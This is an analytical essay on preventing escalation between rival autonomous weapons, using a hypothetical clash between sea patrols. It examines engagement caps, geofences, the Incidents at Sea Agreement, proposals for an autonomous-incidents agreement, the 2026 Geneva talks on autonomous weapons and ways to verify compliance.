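Geofences create a buffer zone when both sides set them back from a boundary. Suppose each sea patrol stays five kilometres from the boundary. A southern boat that loses power would have to drift seven kilometres before it came within three kilometres of the nearest northern boat. In a current of one metre per second, that takes almost two hours, long enough for somebody to send a tow or a warning. However, neither side closely patrols the ten-kilometre strip between them, and a rival might occupy it. A geofence also fails if jamming or false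 satellite signals make the boat's position reading wrong.

Time limits stop a weapon from operating after the situation its commander planned for has passed. American scatterable mines, which artillery or aircraft spread over an area, destroy themselves after a preset period, such as 4 or 48 hours. Cutting a drone's search for targets from 150 minutes to 15 removes about 90% of its chance encounters with friendly or neutral objects, if these occur at a steady rate. But an enemy can wait out the limit, and a limit of minutes cannot stop a clash that lasts seconds.

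Requiring human approval for each shot after the first lets a weapon respond quickly at the start but has a person set the pace from then on. The Patriot standby order was a clumsy version of this, since it applied after the first fratricide and not after every engagement. Scharre credits the human operators with preventing more than two shootdowns by regaining control once the mistake was clear. This doesn't save the first target, though, and approval takes time. If a person needs five seconds for each decision, the weapon can make at most 12 further attacks a minute.

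A defensive-only mode restricts a weapon to shooting at incoming missiles, shells or drones. The Phalanx, an automatic gun on many warships, works this way when it defends a ship against missiles. If the southern boats had followed this rule, they would not have fired at a vessel for using its radar. Shooting down a missile also gives the enemy less reason to respond than sinking a boat does. But an attacker can keep firing, without risking its own boats, until the defender runs out of ammunition.

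Defensive weapons can also hit friendly forces. In February 1991 the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, targeted the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*, though nobody was hurt. Both systems were purely defensive and worked roughly as designed, but their interaction produced a small failure.

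A weapon can also return or disable itself when it loses contact with its operator. Many civilian and military drones already fly a preset route home. A drone that does neither may keep flying, as happened in September 2009 when American operators lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan. It flew towards the border until a crewed American aircraft shot it down. Because an enemy can use jamming to send drones home, a compromise is for a drone that loses contact to hold fire but continue observing.

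### One cap or two

How much a cap limits escalation depends on whether one side or both sides have it. Suppose every engagement by either patrol provokes two by the other one second later. The loop gain is 2 × 2 = 4, so the number of new engagements quadruples every two-second cycle.

Without caps, one mistaken shot by the southern patrol leads to two engagements by the northern patrol, then four by the southern, eight by the northern, 16 by the southern and 32 by the northern. After five seconds, the patrols have made 63 attacks. A cap could instead limit the northern patrol to three engagements an hour.

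1. The southern boat fires once.
2. The northern boats fire twice.
3. The southern boats reply four times.
4. The northern boats would reply eight times, but only one engagement remains under the cap.
5. The southern boats reply twice, and the northern boats cannot respond.

From then on the northern patrol contributes nothing, so the loop gain is zero. The southern boats fire the first shot and reply twice to each of the three northern engagements, which makes 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 southern engagements. If both sides have a cap of three, the southern boats can make only two of the four replies in the third step. The northern boats then use their last engagement, and the exchange stops at three each.

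| Caps | Northern engagements | Southern engagements | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 after five seconds | 21 after five seconds | The exchange keeps growing |
| North only, at three | 3 | 7 | It ends if the southern boats only reply to attacks |
| Both sides, at three | 3 | 3 | It ends |

The condition in the second row matters because, once fighting starts, the southern software may treat every northern boat as a target, whether or not that boat has fired. If it starts a new attack every five seconds, it makes 12 in the next minute against boats that cannot shoot back. Capping only one side therefore ends the feedback but leaves that side open to attack, while a cap on both sides also stops the attacks, whatever their cause.

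### Objections

An enemy that learned of a cap could exploit it, for example by sending three cheap decoys to use it up and then attacking with armed boats. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law raises a similar worry about aggressors who stay just below the threshold. It answers that the metric could account for subtler aggression and that defenders could still respond in proportion. It accepts that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats, but considers these better than a wider war. A government might agree with that in advance, but the crew of a ship under attack would find it harder to accept.

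A better defence against decoys is for the weapon to require human approval once it reaches its cap of three engagements, instead of shutting down. The decoys would then gain the enemy some time, but the weapon could still fire. Keeping the exact number secret would also make it harder for the enemy to time an attack, but a rival that does not know about the cap would not be reassured by it.

Ceasing fire during an attack can be fatal, especially for air defences, so it makes little sense to cap shots at incoming missiles. It makes more sense to cap attacks on the boats, aircraft and batteries that launch them, because these attacks kill people and provoke retaliation. But air defences can mistake an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot batteries did when they identified a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Batteries near friendly air traffic therefore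 need further checks before they fire in self-defence.

Rival militaries also have no common exchange that could halt all their weapons, so Scharre concludes that they will have to build their own fail-safes. The trading simulation gives some reason to think this could work, because even without help from an exchange, limits inside each agent stopped the agents from deepening a price shock. But those agents all worked under one set of controls, while an enemy's weapons might have no limits at all. Only an agreement between rivals could change that.

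Limits in software are also easy to remove. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, replaced most of its American no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can dismiss. A military at war would be under much more pressure to do the same.

Limits that apply only in peacetime and crises answer several of these objections. Air-defence forces already use graded orders. Under "weapons hold" they fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, under "weapons tight" only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. Autonomous weapons could have strict caps and wide buffers under "weapons hold", and looser caps and narrower buffers under "weapons free". A senior commander would decide when to switch. The caps would be strict while an accidental clash could start a war, and looser once a war had begun and one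 more attack mattered less.

A switch that lets commanders loosen the limits creates its own risks. A rival that noticed the change might expect an attack. Players in RAND's wargame changed their systems' autonomy to signal resolve. Commanders would also be most tempted to loosen the limits late in a crisis, when an accident would be most dangerous. Requiring a decision from outside the local command would at least keep a frightened patrol commander from loosening them alone.

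### Limits a state would adopt alone

A state has good reason to adopt limits that protect its own forces, whatever its rivals do. Geofences around friendly bases and flight corridors, expiry times, and required human approval after a first shot near friendly aircraft reduce fratricide. These limits impose little burden in peacetime, and a single military command can apply them to all its weapons.

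A cap on patrols can also benefit the side that adopts it without an agreement. Suppose an uncapped exchange after a false alarm would destroy all 20 northern boats, while a cap of three would limit southern engagements to seven and so save at least 13 boats. Suppose also that in a real attack the northern side would lose ten more boats with the cap than without it. The northern side then loses fewer boats overall with the cap if it faces more than ten false alarms for every 13 real attacks. On a tense but peaceful boundary, false alarms should be far more common than that. The calculation assumes that the southern boats only reply to attacks. If they would keep firing regardless, the case for the cap is weaker.

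States are much less likely to accept caps on missile defence, or weapons that disable themselves when jammed in wartime, because an enemy could exploit either immediately. A wide buffer zone is also hard for one state to maintain alone, since a rival can move its patrols into the empty water.

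## Rules and agreements between rival militaries

A state that keeps its patrols back from a disputed boundary needs some assurance that its rival will not move into the space. The most often cited precedent for such assurances between rival navies is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other closely, made threatening moves and sometimes collided. The Federation of American Scientists dates the first American proposal for talks to March 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two sides needed only two nine-day sessions to reach an agreement. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the naval staffs, who treated the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention.

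The agreement regulated conduct but did not limit the number of ships or weapons. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) summarises its rules. Ships had to stay well clear of each other, avoid hindering the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in busy traffic lanes. Ships on surveillance had to keep their distance. Neither side was allowed to simulate an attack, for example by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. This last rule is the most relevant to the two imagined sea patrols, because aiming a gun at a boat or tracking it with a targeting radar is also the first step of a real attack.

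The two navies met every year to review the agreement and exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés. An officer could therefore complain about a near miss without starting a diplomatic dispute. Such meetings might work even better for autonomous craft, since engineers can correct a bad rule in every craft at once.

The evidence that it reduced incidents is weaker than the agreement's reputation implies. Relations between the two governments were already improving in 1972, so the agreement may not have caused any fall in incidents after that year. Incidents also continued. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the Americans said they had a right to cross. The agreement could not settle that dispute. But both navies kept to it through some of the worst years of the Cold War, which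 suggests that they found it useful.

The agreement also has a gap in its coverage of drones, which matters more every year. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, writes that this conduct would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. He finds similar gaps in a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China and in a multinational code for unplanned encounters at sea, whose definitions appear to leave out uncrewed warships. Under the 2014 memorandum, for example, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge, but there is no rule against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.

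### Rules for autonomous craft

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet, mainly at sea and in the air. The proposal is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and on prize law, the old European rules for warships and privateers in wartime. Much like autonomous boats, those ships spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so states agreed in advance on which vessels a captain could attack and how ships should mark themselves.

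Few people have worked on the idea. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to explore it. One participant in the resulting workshop believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

The table applies the main proposals to the two sea patrols, in the order in which events unfold.

| Measure | Link it would break |
|---|---|
| No-go areas | The two patrols come within range of each other |
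| Signal for loss of control | The northern side takes a drifting boat for an intruder |
| Rules on distance and radar | The northern boat approaches and tracks the southern one |
| Promise not to fire first | The southern boat treats the radar as an attack and fires |
| Marking | Commanders take a decision by software for a decision by a captain |
| Hotline | The clash leads to further attacks elsewhere |

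No-go areas act earliest, but they are hard to agree on. They are most needed in places that both governments claim, where withdrawing can look like giving up the claim. Shugart suggests a milder version that would allow uncrewed craft to enter only if they are unarmed. He doubts that the United States and China would agree on permanent areas, but thinks either country could announce one when tensions rise. An unarmed boat can still show a state's presence, but it cannot return fire, so it adds nothing to the loop gain.

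Under the international collision rules, a crewed ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night. Shugart wants an equivalent signal for uncrewed craft that no longer respond to their operators. The southern boat in the example could have broadcast such a signal as soon as the current took it. An operator could also fake the signal to get a boat across a boundary unchallenged, so the other side would still want to watch the boat, preferably from a distance and without a targeting radar.

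To make a first shot less likely, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state publicly declare that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired upon. If both sides keep to this "shoot-second posture", only a false report of a shot can start a fight. But the promise does not lower the loop gain, so a fight that did start could grow as fast as it would have without the promise.

A stricter rule could also lower the gain. Suppose that only the boat under attack may fire back, with a single shot, and that each shot disables its target 60% of the time. Only 40% of shots then draw a reply, so the loop gain is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. One mistaken shot leads to about 1.7 shots on average, including the first. The drawback is that the other boats in the patrol cannot help the one under attack.

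Marking a craft as autonomous, with paint, lights or a radio broadcast, would help people interpret what it does. A commander who knows that software chose to fire may be more willing to believe the shot was an error. But marking a craft as uncrewed may also encourage attacks on it, as the 2016 survey experiment on drones suggests. Horowitz and Scharre add that a state might mark its craft falsely, and that a rival might misunderstand even an accurate mark, since many weapons switch between more and less autonomous modes.

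A hotline is too slow to interrupt a clash that lasts less than a minute. It becomes useful afterwards, particularly if caps on both sides have stopped the shooting and each government must decide whether to lift its own. The two militaries could also use the line before a deployment to announce that autonomous boats will be in an area and answer questions about how they behave. However, according to Shugart, Chinese officials tend to treat military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, so they may cut the line when it is most needed.

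These are all confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of unintended war through information and predictable conduct, without requiring anyone to disarm. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that rivals share their methods for testing military AI, which could prevent some false alarms. The drawback is that better testing will also make a rival's weapons more effective.

### The talks in Geneva

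Diplomats have concentrated instead on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for more than a decade, and in 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible instrument.

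Support for a treaty grew as the draft developed. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the growth from a joint statement by 42 countries in September 2025. A year later, 76 countries were ready to negotiate, 70 of them members of the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

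The experts adopted their report by consensus in September 2026, but only after late changes. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the report. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons and to their predictability and reliability.

The convention's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate narrowed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, states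 had a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions.

The experts will therefore meet again in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether the result will be binding until after the drafting, according to the legal news service Jurist. Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks states serious about rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

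The main positions differ more on the form of the rules than on whether the law of war applies, which everyone accepts.

- **The United States** prefers voluntary norms. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law, as a confidence-building measure.
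- **Russia** sees no convincing case for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that war does.
- **China** supports developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In 2022 it had proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which among other things nobody can stop once they have started.
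- **Supporters of a treaty**, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, want a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it.
- **The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)** also wants a binding treaty and regretted the November outcome. In ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

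China's 2022 proposal would do little to prevent fast clashes, because both sea patrols could have a working stop command and still sink each other before anyone used it. The Red Cross's additions would protect civilians and soldiers trying to surrender, but they would not have prevented the clash either, because they would still allow attacks on warships.

### One weapon at a time

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, has no provision on how autonomous weapons affect each other. It defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. A swarm could count as one weapon under this definition, so the rules could cover an error that spreads inside it. Two rival patrols would not count as one weapon, because they are not integrated with each other, and neither would an air-defence battery and a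 passing allied drone.

Some of the draft's provisions would still limit a clash. States were to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously, and to make sure that someone can deactivate it in time. A cap on engagements limits interactions whatever its purpose, and if all states adopted one, both sides in a clash would have it. But the draft set no numbers, so a cap of 500 engagements would apparently have satisfied it. These restrictions were still in the draft according to Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). After the report's adoption, Panama complained that the report lacked some of the practical guidance on human control, so the restrictions may not have survived intact.

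The draft would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". There is only a weak argument that this covers a weapon whose encounters with a rival's weapons are unpredictable. The clause refers to the effects that international humanitarian law, the law of war, requires an attacker to anticipate and limit, and that law mainly protects civilians and others who are not fighting. Two uncrewed patrols could destroy each other far from any civilian without breaking that law.

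Timing is another problem because, on the usual view, the law of war starts to apply between two states only when one uses armed force against the other. The drift, the approach and the radar contact all come before that. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text refers only to the law of war, while earlier versions covered international law in general. The change removed a possible link to the rules on when states may use force at all, which matter most in a peacetime encounter.

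These omissions reflect the convention's purpose, which is to limit suffering in war. Its members have focused on whether a person controls each weapon. The states most likely to fight each other have usually handled the prevention of accidental wars themselves.

### The Political Declaration

In February 2023, the United States launched the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it pledge to test military AI rigorously, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

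The declaration is not legally binding, and it is unclear how much weight the present American administration gives it. The United States took the same non-binding approach in Geneva, where it asked for voluntary exchanges of information. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI, such as those around the declaration.

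The declaration could reduce fratricide, since many of its endorsers are allies who fight together and would benefit from each other's testing. It does much less to limit escalation. Its measures cover each state's management of its own systems, with no rules for how those systems should act when they meet a rival's, and the most important rivals have not joined.

### Checking conduct instead of code

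If two rivals agreed on limits, each would want to check that the other was keeping them, which is hard to do with software. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can verify a software cap on engagements in this way, and an engineer could remove the cap with an update an hour after the inspectors left.

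Inspection also exposes secrets. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off, in which the openness that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to a rival. An inspector who reads a boat's code to confirm its cap may also learn which decoys would fool it. According to a UN transcript, Turkey told the experts' final session in September that their report should not require states to share source code or training data.

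Horowitz and Scharre reply that a military can see how a rival's boat behaves even if it cannot read the boat's code. To check a three-kilometre distance rule, it only needs to know whether the boat stayed that far away, not why. Such checks need no inspectors and can be fairly quick. If a rival's boats broke the rule in 5% of encounters, 59 encounters would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

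Watching a rival's boats is a good way to check compliance with rules that apply in every encounter, such as those on distance, lights and radar. It is much less useful for checking a promise not to fire first. After a hundred quiet encounters, a rival would still know almost nothing about what a boat would do if it detected a targeting radar, because nobody has pointed one at it. The rivals could stage a demonstration, but the boats might run different software for it. Even visible conduct can be disputed. After a US drone crashed in the Black Sea in March 2023, Russia denied that its jet had touched it, and the United States published video from the drone's camera.

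States also keep their rules of engagement secret, but they can publish a promise that reveals only part of them. A government could declare that its boats will never fire first at a vessel more than five kilometres away, without disclosing what they do at closer range. The rival would then know where its vessels are safe, which is enough to prevent many accidents. It would also know where it could gather its boats before an attack, so the government has to choose a distance at which its own boats could still respond.

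The hardest problem is a rival that tests the limits on purpose. Shugart writes that China deliberately raises the perception of risk to discourage American operations near its coast, and that confidence-building measures do not stop a state that has decided to escalate. A promise not to fire first also leaves a rival free to jam a boat, blind its cameras or tow it away. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. An agreement would have to prohibit these acts by name and allow some response short of firing, such as calling in a crewed ship.

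Agreements can still limit the damage when a state breaks them. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, including restrictions on firearms. In June 2020 their troops fought there with clubs and stones, and at least 24 soldiers died, but neither side opened fire. Shugart thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths. A boat armed only with missiles has no less deadly weapon to use, which is another reason to give it a way to respond without shooting.

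An agreement that prevents accidents may also make each remaining violation look more hostile. Suppose that rival boats come too close 100 times a year, 90 times by accident and ten times on purpose. A commander who sees one approach can assume a 90% chance that it is an accident. If an agreement prevents 80 of the accidents, only half of the remaining 20 approaches are accidental. Boats come too close far less often, but each approach is more likely to be hostile, and software that takes this into account will be quicker to fire.

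Militaries also break rules when obeying them becomes too dangerous. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. Prize law effectively required them to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which left them exposed, so they stopped complying. A promise not to fire first has the same weakness if the first salvo could decide the battle, and Shugart argues that it often does in naval missile warfare. Keeping the promise adds little risk when only a few scattered patrol boats are involved, but it could endanger a whole fleet. The promise is therefore most realistic in peacetime, for small uncrewed craft whose loss a navy can accept.

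Rivals can begin without the consensus of 128 states. Shugart's simplest option is for the United States to declare that it will apply its existing agreements with China, and the multinational code, to uncrewed ships and aircraft. China might suspect a trick in rules the Americans chose, and it would be free to ignore them. But American boats would at least behave in ways Chinese engineers could observe and plan for. A negotiated amendment could follow, perhaps drafted by naval officers, as in 1972.
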